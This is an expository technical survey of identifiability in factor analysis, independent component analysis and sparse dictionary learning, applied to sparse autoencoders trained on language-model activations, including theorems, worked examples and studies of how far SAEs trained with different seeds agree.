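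Edwin Wilson raised the problem in his review of Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence, and psychometricians have argued about it ever since. In the 1980s, David Bartholomew held that the indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty. Given the test scores, a factor has a range of probable values, and in his view reporting that range is enough. Peeters replies that this describes the indeterminacy in other words without resolving it. Neither side disputes the algebra, and the range is wide whenever ρ² is low.

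Adding tests reduces the indeterminacy. If 30 tests measured verbal ability, each with a loading of 0.5, the lowest possible correlation between two valid sets of scores would be 0.82. With 300 such tests, it would be 0.98. Peeters proves that the indeterminacy vanishes as the number of observed variables grows without limit.

An SAE is in a worse position, because it usually has far more latents than x has coordinates. Its encoder returns a definite number z_j for each latent, but z_j, like f̂, is a prediction computed from x and need not equal the hidden quantity it estimates.

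### Independence in place of zero correlation

ICA drops the assumption of a normal distribution and assumes that the components are independent, which is stronger than assuming they are uncorrelated. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, whereas zero correlation only rules out a linear relationship. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents ICA as a search for the linear transformation that makes the components of the data as independent as possible. Comon contrasts it with principal component analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance and imposes independence only up to the second order, meaning that the covariances between components are zero.

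A standard application is separating the voices of several speakers recorded by several microphones. The model is

x = Ls,

where s lists the hidden sources. In the basic version there are as many sources as observed variables, L is invertible, and there is no noise.

Comon's theorem applies to a vector s of independent sources, at most one of which is Gaussian. If K is an invertible matrix and the entries of Ks are also independent, then K can only reorder the sources and multiply each by a nonzero number. If two analysts explain the same recordings with such sources, each analyst's sources are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, so both have found the same sources up to order, sign and scale.

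Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*, gives a simple proof based on second derivatives, and Hyvärinen and colleagues present a similar one. Covariances do the first part of the work. If we scale both sets of variables to be uncorrelated with variance 1, the transformation between them must be a rotation, y = Qs. Because the sources are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a sum with one term per source. Its matrix of second derivatives is therefore diagonal, with an entry d_i for each source. Written in terms of y, the matrix becomes

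Q diag(d_1, …, d_n) Qᵀ.

If the entries of y are also independent, this matrix must be diagonal too, at every point.

For a Gaussian source with variance 1, the log density is a constant minus s²/2, so d_i is −1 everywhere. If all the sources are Gaussian, the matrix is Q(−I)Qᵀ = −I for every rotation Q, so every rotation satisfies the condition. In two dimensions, the data form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation.

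For a non-Gaussian source, d_i varies from point to point, so we can find a point where all the d_i differ. A symmetric matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of unit eigenvectors, up to order and sign. Since the matrix is diagonal, its eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes, so Q can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. The argument still works if one source is Gaussian, because we can choose a point where the other entries differ from −1. If two sources are Gaussian, both entries are −1 everywhere, and we can mix the two sources by a rotation without changing their joint distribution. This proof assumes smooth densities, but the general theorem, based on work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s, doesn't need that assumption.

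By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. ICA programs therefore often search for the combinations of the observed variables that are furthest from Gaussian.

The order, sign and scale of independent components remain free however much data we collect. The scale is free for the same reason as in latent rescaling, and the sign is free because the multiplier here can also be negative. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the usual choice of variance 1 "a mere convention" and note that the real variance of a source is unidentifiable. The model also doesn't rank the sources, whereas principal component analysis ranks its components by variance. Reporting that one independent component is twice as strong as another therefore requires an additional rule for comparing them.

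### More sources than dimensions

The version of ICA relevant to SAEs is overcomplete ICA, in which L has more columns than rows. Hyvärinen and colleagues cite Eriksson and Koivunen's 2004 identifiability results for this case. Only the directions of the sources can be recovered, not their values.

If every source is non-Gaussian and no two columns of L are parallel, the distribution of x determines the number of columns and the direction of each. In principle, two microphones are enough to find the directions of any number of sources. But even one Gaussian source can now make its direction ambiguous, because if the other sources have Gaussian parts, we can sometimes change that direction and adjust those parts without changing the distribution of x.

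We can't recover the values of the sources because there are more unknowns than equations. Suppose three sources have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and we observe x = (1, 1). The sources could have the values (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), among infinitely many others. Even if we know L exactly, we can't tell which of these is correct. If we also know how the sources are distributed, we can say which values are more probable, but not which are the actual ones.

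The data sometimes determine the distributions of the sources. Under technical conditions, ten observed variables are typically enough for up to 220 sources. In other cases, different source distributions produce the same data. Take four non-Gaussian sources with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose that those along (1, 0) and (0, 1) each contain a Gaussian part with variance 1. Together these parts form a round Gaussian cloud. Gaussian parts with variance 0.5 along (1, 1) and (1, −1) form the same cloud, so we can replace the first pair of Gaussian parts with the second without changing the distribution of x or the directions of the sources.

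All these results assume unlimited data. When many sources of similar strength contribute at once, their sum is nearly Gaussian, and the small deviations from a Gaussian that identify the directions are hard to measure in a finite sample.

### Four corners of a square

Independence and sparsity can lead to different answers on the same data. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent sources, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x = (s₁, s₂). The data then lie on the four corners of a square. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives

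f₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and f₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

| Independent sources (s₁, s₂) | Rotated factors (f₁, f₂) |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, −1.41) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The rotated factors have variance 1, like the sources. They are uncorrelated because their product is always zero, but they are not independent, since f₂ must be zero whenever f₁ is nonzero. Both descriptions have the same covariance matrix, so factor analysis gives no reason to prefer either.

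ICA returns s₁ and s₂, which are independent and further from Gaussian than f₁ and f₂. The average fourth power is 1 for a source and 2 for a rotated factor, compared with 3 for a Gaussian variable with variance 1. A method that maximizes sparsity returns f₁ and f₂, because only one of them is nonzero at a time and their absolute values add up to 1.41, compared with 2 for the sources. This sum falls steadily as we rotate from the sources to f₁ and f₂, so ICA's solution is the least sparse by this measure. Varimax also returns f₁ and f₂ if we apply it to the factor values instead of the loadings, because the squares of f₁ and f₂ vary between 0 and 2 while the squares of the sources are always 1.

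Suppose, for example, that s₁ encodes whether a sentence is a question or a statement, and s₂ whether it is in French or English. A ReLU SAE, whose activations cannot be negative, could represent these sentences with four latents in at least two ways. The first has one latent each for questions, statements, French and English, and two of them fire on every sentence, each with an activation of 1. The second has one latent each for French questions, French statements, English questions and English statements, and only one fires on each sentence, with an activation of 1.41. Both reconstruct x perfectly if the dictionary columns have length 1. The penalty on activations is proportional to their sum, which is 2 in the first version and 1.41 in the second, so training favours the second.

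The same data can lead to latents for single properties in an SAE with a small dictionary and for combinations of properties in an SAE with a larger one. An SAE with only two latents cannot give each corner of the square its own latent. It can still reconstruct the square by setting the decoder offset to one corner, such as (−1, −1), and using one latent for each source, with activations of 0 or 2.

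No amount of data from this distribution would show which description is right, because a model that sets two switches independently and a model that picks one of four states at random produce the same four points equally often. Evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as whether later layers respond to French the same way in questions and statements. But unequal frequencies can count against the independent description. If the four corners, in the order of the table, occurred 40, 10, 10 and 40 per cent of the time, no linear transformation would make the components independent, but the description with four exclusive states would still fit.

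### Rotating a linear autoencoder

An autoencoder without a nonlinearity or a sparsity penalty has the same rotational freedom as factor analysis. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a simplified model of an SAE. Its decoder W has k orthonormal columns, its code is z = Wᵀx, and its reconstruction is WWᵀx. Training it to minimize reconstruction error finds the k-dimensional subspace in which the activations vary most.

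Replacing W with WQ, for any rotation Q, gives the reconstruction

WQ(WQ)ᵀx = WQQᵀWᵀx = WWᵀx,

so no reconstruction changes on any input. The code does change, from z to Qᵀz. Gupte and colleagues prove that a linear probe on the full code keeps its scores if its weights change from a to Qᵀa, since (Qᵀa)ᵀQᵀz = aᵀz.

Rotating the latents can make a probe that reads only one of them less accurate. Suppose we want to predict z₁, where z₁ and z₂ are the two sources of the square. Before rotation, a probe on the first latent is always right. After a 45-degree rotation, the first latent is (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which is zero half of the time, so the best probe on it is right 75 per cent of the time. A probe on both latents is still always right.

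Low reconstruction error and accurate probes trained on all the latents are therefore weak evidence about individual latents, because a linear autoencoder would do equally well with any choice of axes. With as many latents as dimensions, it could reconstruct x perfectly whichever axes it used. Probes trained on only a few latents are more informative because their accuracy depends on the axes.

Gupte and colleagues found such a difference between full and restricted probes in real SAEs. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, for five generations, each on text produced by the previous one, and trained a control model on real text for the same number of steps. They then fine-tuned the original SAE on each new model. This removed most of the gap in reconstruction quality between the two series of models, and probes on the full code performed about as well as in the control. Probes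 on only the one, two or five most relevant latents still performed worse than in the control, so the information was still in the code but had spread over more latents.

The linear argument shows only that such a result is possible. As Gupte and colleagues note, it does not imply that fine-tuning rotated the latents, and a real SAE's nonlinearity rules out most rotations. They found no robust loss of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model. They trained each series of models with only one seed, so the Pythia result could be partly due to chance differences between training runs.

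### Which assumptions hold for sparse autoencoders

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, propose a statistical model of the activations that SAEs decompose. In this model, each activation vector is a sum of feature directions with non-negative, mostly zero coefficients, and there can be more features than dimensions. The model has the same linear form as ICA but makes different assumptions about the components.

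| Assumption | Basic ICA | SAE on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear mixing | Required | Built into the decoder |
| Non-Gaussian components | Required, with one exception | Holds, since a mostly zero activation is not Gaussian |
| Independent components | Required | Doubtful |
| No noise | Required | Fails, since reconstruction is imperfect |
| No more components than dimensions | Required | Usually fails |
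| Sparse components | Not required | Encouraged or enforced in training |
| Non-negative components | Not required | Enforced by the ReLU |

If the decoder could be an arbitrary nonlinear function instead of a linear one, independence would no longer identify the sources, even if they were all non-Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a 1952 construction by Darmois that turns almost any function of the data into one of a set of independent components.

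The assumption that features are independent is hard to defend for language. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence whose last word should be "burglary", where the model combines a feature for muddy footprints with one for a broken window. Both features are more likely in a crime story than in a recipe, so the presence of one makes the other more probable. Comon's theorem and its overcomplete extension do not apply when features are dependent in this way. A TopK SAE adds a dependence of its own, because it selects exactly k latents for each token, and selecting one leaves fewer places for the rest. With thousands of latents, this effect is probably small compared with the dependence that comes from shared topics.

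Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that when the data contain noise, knowing the mixing matrix is not enough to recover the sources, because we cannot remove all the noise. The same would be true of an SAE even with a correct dictionary, because some of what the encoder assigns to a latent may belong to the part of x that the dictionary cannot explain.

Requiring activations to be non-negative replaces some of the missing assumptions. It fixes the sign of each latent, which ICA leaves free, and rules out many changes of latent basis. Suppose an invertible matrix M turns one non-negative code into another, and in both codes every latent sometimes fires alone. When latent j fires alone in the first code, the second code is a positive multiple of column j of M, so that column has no negative entries. The same argument in reverse shows that M⁻¹ has no negative entries. M and M⁻¹ can both be non-negative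 only if M reorders the latents and multiplies each by a positive number.

This argument applies only when an invertible matrix relates the two codes, which need not be the case for two SAEs with more latents than dimensions. Results for non-negative matrix factorization do not carry over directly either, because that method requires the data as well as the components to be non-negative, while residual-stream activations take both signs.

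Token order is another possible source of information. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that linear sources can also be identified from how they change over time, for instance if each has a different correlation with its own past. Text has such structure, since a topic can persist for paragraphs while punctuation appears only briefly. The standard SAE loss ignores this structure because it treats every token separately.

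When there are more latents than dimensions, sparsity is the main assumption left for choosing among codes. In the example with x = (1, 1), it favours (0, 0, 1) over (1, 1, 0), although both reconstruct x exactly. But preferring sparse codes does not guarantee that only one dictionary fits the data. Chen and colleagues note that the factorization in their model is not unique, so they add further conditions on the features and coefficients to make it identifiable.

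## When does sparsity fix the feature directions?

If a dictionary D has more columns than rows, some nonzero vectors v satisfy Dv = 0. Adding such a vector to a code z changes the code but not the reconstruction, because D(z + v) = Dz. For an SAE with 4,096 latents on 768-dimensional activations, these vectors lie in a null space of at least 3,328 dimensions. Requiring codes to be sparse can rule out all but one of the codes that give the same reconstruction. With enough varied data, sparsity can also determine the dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns. But the theorems that prove this rely on assumptions that trained SAEs probably violate.

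### One sparse code for each input

Suppose first that we know the dictionary, and call a code k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Two k-sparse codes differ in at most 2k entries. If both reconstruct the same x, their difference lies in the null space, which is impossible when every set of 2k columns of D is linearly independent. This requirement is called the spark condition. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, write it as

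Dz = Dz′ implies z = z′, for all k-sparse z and z′.

In the earlier example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), any two directions are linearly independent, so codes with one active latent are unique. If two latents may be active, x = (1, 1) has two codes, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), because their difference lies in the null space.

An overcomplete dictionary needs at least 2k dimensions to meet the condition, so 768 dimensions is well above the minimum of 80 for k = 40. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that almost every matrix with enough rows meets the condition. But a trained dictionary is not a random matrix, so this result doesn't guarantee that it does, and nobody knows an efficient way to check in general.

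Finding the sparsest code is also intractable in general, so programs usually minimize the sum of the absolute activations instead, which is similar to the penalty in a ReLU SAE. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing*, which uses this method, notes that the method needs somewhat more measurements than an exact search for the sparsest code.

### From sparse codes to a unique dictionary

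In SAE training the dictionary is unknown too. Write the data as x_i = Dz_i with k-sparse codes, and suppose that a rival dictionary D′ of the same size reproduces them exactly with its own k-sparse codes z′_i. Hillar and Sommer prove that if D satisfies the spark condition and the codes are varied enough, then

D′ = DPΛ and z′_i = Λ⁻¹Pᵀz_i for every i,

where P reorders the columns and the diagonal matrix Λ rescales them. Only the order and scale remain free, and in an SAE the scales must be positive because activations are. The rival doesn't have to satisfy the spark condition itself, so the theorem covers any dictionary a training run might produce, as long as its codes are k-sparse and exact.

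The proof is geometric. With k = 1, every data point is a multiple of one column, so the data lie on m lines through the origin, and the rival needs a column along each line. With k = 2, the data lie on planes, one for each pair of latents that fire together. The rival has a limited number of pairs, so if a plane contains enough points, the rival must use the same pair for at least two points in different directions. Those two points span the plane, so the rival's pair spans it too. Under the spark condition, planes that share a latent meet along its direction and planes that share none meet only at the origin, so the lines where planes cross are the individual directions.

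Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment on photographs that illustrates this. It used a random matrix to compress each 16-by-16-pixel patch into half as many numbers, then ran sparse coding on the result. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the small striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Changing the coordinates had changed the directions but not the codes, as in a change of activation basis.

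### How much data the theorems require

The set of latents that fire on an input is called the support of its code. With random codes, Hillar and Sommer require k + 1 examples of every possible support, or (k + 1) × C(m, k) in total, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m latents. For m = 4,096 and k = 40, this is about 10⁹⁸. Nelson and colleagues trained language-model SAEs of this size on 512 million activation vectors.

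Garfinkle and Hillar don't require every support to occur. They need only a list of supports in which each latent appears equally often and is the only latent common to all the supports that contain it. For example, if 4,096 latents are arranged in a 64 by 64 grid, the 128 rows and columns can serve as the supports, because each latent is the only one in both its row and its column. The dictionary columns have to be linearly independent only within the union of any two listed supports. If the reconstruction error is at most ε, and ε is small enough, the recovered dictionary columns are off by at most a constant times ε.

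Their theorem still requires more than (k − 1) × C(m, k) examples of each listed support, though in their small simulations a small fraction of that was usually enough. It also covers dictionaries that are too large, which matters because researchers choose the size of an SAE without knowing how many features the model has. If the rival dictionary has m′ columns instead of m, at least m − (r − 1)(m′ − m) of the original columns reappear in it. In the grid r is 2, so an SAE with ten extra latents recovers at least 4,086 of the 4,096 directions. With twice as many latents as features, the theorem doesn't guarantee recovering any of them.

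Much less data is enough when the dictionary is square. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, assume that D is invertible and that each latent fires independently with a small probability, with positive and negative values equally likely. With on the order of n log n examples, the factorization is then, with high probability, unique among those whose latents fire no more often than the most frequently active original latent. This is because two latents rarely fire on the same inputs, so any mixture of them fires more often than either alone. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, drop the random model. For square or smaller dictionaries with a fixed share of zeros in the codes, their result requires a number of examples proportional to the number of columns, if the examples are well spread.

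Neither result applies to an SAE with more latents than dimensions. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) covers that case with a modest amount of data, but only for very sparse codes. Its exact recovery theorem limits the number of active latents to the order of n^(1/5) and m^(1/6). Ignoring the unknown constants, both limits are about 4 for n = 768 and m = 4,096, while an SAE of that size might have 40 active latents.

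| Dictionary | Codes | Examples sufficient for uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Any 2k columns independent | k-sparse, every support occurs | (k + 1) × C(m, k), drawn at random |
| Columns independent on any two listed supports | k-sparse, each latent singled out by its supports | More than (k − 1) × C(m, k) per listed support |
| Square and invertible | Random, independent and symmetric | About n log n, times a constant |

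### Feature splitting and low co-occurrence

Chen and colleagues allow the number of features to be unknown. The data are DZ, where the matrix Z holds the codes. They compare D with the dictionary D′ of any other factorization D′Z′ of the same data within a given class. They call D ε-identifiable within that class if the columns of every such D′ can be sorted into groups, one for each column d_j of D, so that some non-negative combination of the columns in group j has a cosine of at least 1 − ε with d_j. A larger dictionary may therefore split one feature into several latents, for example French into French prose and French dialogue. If the two dictionaries have the same size, their columns can differ only in order, scale and a small error.

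After scaling every code to length 1, they impose four conditions:

- Each token contains at most s features, where s stays fixed as the number of features grows.
- A feature's average activation on the tokens where it is present does not shrink towards zero.
- Among the tokens that contain one feature, the share that also contain any given other feature is far below 1/√m, where m is the number of features.
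- The cosine between any two directions approaches zero.

Under these conditions, they prove that the data have a factorization that is ε-identifiable, with ε approaching zero. They do this by showing that the code matrix is almost invertible from one side, so suitable weighted sums of tokens isolate each feature.

The co-occurrence condition is strict. With 4,096 features, the threshold 1/√m is about 1.6 per cent, so features for muddy footprints and broken windows would have to co-occur far less than that, even though both belong in crime stories. In a synthetic test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, where the threshold is 6.25 per cent, the share of features that the SAE recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that threshold. The theorem also compares only factorizations that meet all four conditions, so it does not rule out a rival description of the data from a trained SAE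 whose latents often fire together.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond*, study when an SAE's latents equal the true features. Their SAE has no offsets and uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding, and each true feature is independently absent with probability S. If S approaches 1 and there are at least as many latents as features, the true directions minimize the reconstruction error. If the two numbers are equal, they prove that this solution is unique, which must mean up to order, since renumbering the latents does not change the loss.

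As S approaches 1, almost every nonzero input contains a single feature, as in the k = 1 case. Language is unlikely to be that sparse. Even if tokens had only one feature on average, about 42 per cent of those with at least one would have two or more.

Cui and colleagues also argue from counterexamples that extreme sparsity is necessary. Their example has features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with the first two active at strength 1. The encoder computes (1, 1, −1). A TopK SAE that keeps one latent loses a feature, but a ReLU correctly returns (1, 1, 0). The example shows only that k must be at least the number of active features.

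### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Even if every run learned the same dictionary, the codes could still differ. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary in which two different pairs of columns span the same plane. For k = 2, the columns could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The vector (1, 1) then has two codes, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.75, 0.75). Both are 2-sparse and exact, so a TopK SAE's loss is the same for either. Nelson and colleagues also show that any continuous k-sparse encoder for such a dictionary can be replaced by another with the same reconstruction error that activates different latents on some inputs.

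This impossibility theorem concerns one specially built dictionary, whose columns all lie in a k-dimensional subspace. When k = 40 and activations have 768 dimensions, such a dictionary would reconstruct real activations badly, so training is unlikely to produce it. The alternative encoder may also be too complicated for the single layer that most SAEs use. The theorem still shows that comparing dictionaries alone is not enough.

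To exclude such cases, they use a quantitative version of the spark condition, the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for all sufficiently sparse z, so that reconstructions have nearly the same length as their codes. For two unit-length columns with cosine c, the smallest possible δ is |c|. Checking every combination of latents is infeasible, so their approximate restricted isometry condition considers only combinations that occur. It takes the supports of any two observed inputs, combines them, and requires the inequality to hold with δ below 1 for codes on those latents.

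In practice they measure an average deviation, which can be low even when some deviations are large, whereas δ depends on the largest one. Their TopK SAE on language-model activations scored 0.18, which is compatible with a ten-dimensional null space among the 80 latents in a combined support.

Their theorem makes two further assumptions about the codes:

- Richness: for every latent, some two observed supports have only that latent in common, and any two latents also occur in a pair of supports with no overlap.
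- Diversity: on each observed support, the activations fill some region of k-dimensional space, instead of lying on a thinner surface within it.

Suppose two SAEs meet these conditions and both reconstruct every input with an error of at most ε. If ε is small enough, each latent i in the first has a partner π(i) in the second, and with a suitable sign s_i,

‖d_i − s_i d′_π(i)‖ ≤ 4(1 + 2/α)√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ)),

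where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²) and ζ measures the diversity of the codes. The signs appear because the theorem also covers SAEs with negative activations. A similar bound holds for the codes, and both bounds shrink to zero with ε. The proof again matches subspaces first and then uses their intersections to match latents.

The diversity assumption replaces an earlier one that Nelson and colleagues found too weak when they translated the proof into Lean, a proof-checking language. The proof needs k varied codes that share a support in the second SAE as well as in the first, and the earlier assumption did not guarantee them. Lean now checks the main argument, but the step from the new assumption to those codes is proved by hand.

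The requirement that ε be small is severe:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)).

For k = 40 and activation vectors of length 1, as in their experiments, the right-hand side cannot exceed about 0.007. The mean squared errors they report for Pythia-160M are between 0.15 and 0.18, which correspond to a typical error of about 0.4, so the theorem gives no guarantee for those SAEs. SAEs can also agree without meeting the bound, since one of their SAE variants agreed almost perfectly across seeds on synthetic data with an error of about 0.03.

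### Where trained SAEs break the assumptions

Features that always occur together violate richness. Kong and Lucey (2015), in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*, study dictionaries whose columns are active together in fixed blocks. Sparsity determines the blocks, but an invertible matrix can still mix the columns inside each one. If two features always occur together, the data therefore fix the plane they span but not their directions within it. Requiring activations to be non-negative rules out some of these mixtures.

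Hierarchies cause a similar problem even when the broader feature sometimes occurs without the narrower one. Suppose a model has a feature for Romance languages and separate features for French and Spanish. Every support that contains French also contains Romance, so no two supports have only French in common. An SAE can also get a sparser code than the true dictionary gives by adding the Romance direction to both the French and Spanish directions, so that one latent fires on French text instead of two.

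One response is to train on the differences between the activation vectors of pairs of texts, as Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) do in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. If one text describes a pink, round, matte frame and the other a grey, round, metallic one, the shape cancels out and only the colour and texture remain. They assume that concepts combine linearly and that the concepts that vary have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more varying concepts than dimensions. Under these assumptions, if the changes are varied enough, sparsity identifies the varying concepts up to order and scale, but it can't separate concepts that always change together.

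Sparsity also fails to fix the directions of features that fill a plane or a curve. For example, activations for a cyclic quantity such as the time of day might be spread evenly around a circle. Twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart reconstruct every point exactly, with the two nearest latents active. Rotating all twelve by 10 degrees works equally well, so the data determine the plane but no particular set of directions. The restricted isometry condition fails here because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

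The circle also violates diversity, because its points vary in only one way while two latents fire. Nelson and colleagues consider such cases pathological. These cases may be less unusual in a TopK SAE, which allows k latents for every token, however simple the token's activation vector is.

Opposite directions are another obstacle. Since activations cannot be negative, an SAE that needs both d and −d has to store them as two latents, and Nelson and colleagues cite earlier work that found many such pairs. The two columns are linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails, and the restricted isometry condition also fails once each latent fires on some input. The proofs no longer apply, but the codes can still be unique in practice. For example, 3d equals 4d + 1(−d), but the second code requires both latents to fire at once, which a penalty on activations discourages. Nelson and colleagues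 avoid opposite pairs by allowing negative activations and keeping the k largest in absolute value.

The encoder may also be too simple to find the best code even when that code is unique. For example, suppose the encoder and decoder both use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). The exact code for x = (1, 1, 0) uses the first two latents, but the encoder computes 1, 1 and 1.2, so keeping the top two selects the third latent and drops a correct one. With three latents in three dimensions, a different encoder matrix could fix this. With more latents than dimensions, no matrix can undo D for all codes, so the sparsifying step has to remove the interference and sometimes fails. Nelson and colleagues test an encoder that revises its code over five rounds.

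### Repeatable answers and true ones

The theorem by Nelson et al. is about statistical identifiability, meaning agreement between runs, whereas Joshi et al. and Cui et al. call a method identifiable only if it recovers the true features.

The classical theorems connect the two meanings by assuming that the activations really are k-sparse combinations of the columns of a dictionary that meets the stated conditions. The true dictionary is then an exact sparse fit. Since there is only one such fit up to order and scale, any run that finds an exact sparse fit has found the true dictionary, up to order and scale.

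Without that assumption, different runs can learn the same wrong features. In the Romance language example, the merged latents reconstruct the activations with fewer active units than the true features do, so every well-trained SAE might learn them. More data or more seeds would make the result look more convincing without correcting it. Sparse coding of natural images also finds similar striped patterns across many algorithms and datasets. Garfinkle and Hillar offer uniqueness theorems as a step towards explaining this consistency, but consistency alone would not prove that the images were generated from those patterns.

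Disagreement between runs is more informative, but its meaning depends on what we expect the runs to share. Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs that reveal different candidate mechanisms cannot both be correct. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, however, two SAEs with different latents can still be compatible with the same features, because each may split those features differently.

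## How far do separately trained sparse autoencoders agree?

Trained SAEs do not meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, so researchers have to measure how closely two of them agree. They usually train several SAEs on the same model's activations, with identical settings but different seeds, and compare the dictionaries. Depending on the study, between 2 and 75 per cent of latents have a counterpart in another run. Much of this spread comes from differences in how the studies define agreement, how many latents their SAEs have, and how they train them. Most of the studies find that latents that fire often are more likely to reappear than those that fire rarely.

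### Matching latents

Since latents have no fixed order, researchers first pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other, usually by the cosine between their decoder directions. The cosine is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Nearest matching pairs each latent in the first SAE with the most similar latent in the second, so several latents can be paired with the same one. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total cosine.

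Suppose latent a has cosines of 0.9 with c and 0.5 with d, while latent b has cosines of 0.8 with c and 0.1 with d. Nearest matching pairs both a and b with c. One-to-one matching pairs a with d and b with c, because that gives a higher total cosine (0.5 + 0.8) than the alternative (0.9 + 0.1). In practice the choice of method makes little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 per cent.

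Most studies count two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7, an angle of at most 46 degrees. A match is evidence of similarity because this threshold is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15. But feature a can match b, and b can match c, while a and c are perpendicular, so a chain of matches across several SAEs need not follow a single feature.

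Two latents can also have the same direction but fire on different inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that similarity in direction and in activation can disagree completely, even if both SAEs reconstruct every input exactly. For example, suppose two SAEs each split French into a prose latent and a dialogue latent, and all four latents have the same direction. The prose latent of one SAE then has a cosine of 1 with the dialogue latent of the other, but the two never fire on the same token.

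The reverse can happen when one feature implies another. Suppose the Romance-language latent R fires whenever the French latent F does. An identity discussed by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, then gives, for any positive λ,

z_R d_R + z_F d_F = (z_R + λz_F) d_R + z_F (d_F − λd_R).

Both sides reconstruct the same vector, and both latents fire on the same tokens as before, but the French direction has changed. If d_R and d_F are perpendicular and λ is 1.1, the cosine between the old and new French directions is 0.67. A study with a cosine threshold of 0.7 would report that the French latent had no match.

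Researchers compare firing patterns directly by matching the latents, then dividing the number active in both SAEs by the number active in either. If each SAE activates 40 latents on a token and 23 of them correspond, the overlap is 23/57, or about 0.40. Researchers can also compare how the latents affect the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs have similar effects on the output, alongside how many have a high decoder cosine.

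### Means and thresholds

A mean cosine and a share above a threshold can give different impressions of the same dictionaries. Consider two pairs of SAEs with the same mean:

| Cosines of the matched latents | Mean | Share at 0.6 or more | Share at 0.7 or more | Share at 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.74 | 0.74 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 30% at 0.95, 70% at 0.65 | 0.74 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

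At a threshold of 0.7 the first pair looks perfectly stable and the second mostly unstable. At 0.8 the order reverses.

Measured agreement between SAEs depends on the matching rule, and a stricter rule can lower it sharply. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one setting, 48 per cent of latents had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7 per cent also had an encoder cosine above 0.7 with the same counterpart.

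All these shares give every latent equal weight, even those that contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction. Suvorikova and colleagues instead weighted each latent by its mean squared activation, after scaling the dictionary columns to length 1, so a rare, weak latent adds little to the measured disagreement. They still found that such latents account for a substantial part of the disagreement between larger dictionaries.

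### Agreement between seeds

The best-known evidence of disagreement comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026; preprint January 2025). Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs on the outputs of MLP blocks, using the same data in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared about 30 per cent of their latents, and two with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent.

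Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE had a cosine similarity of just 0.10. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

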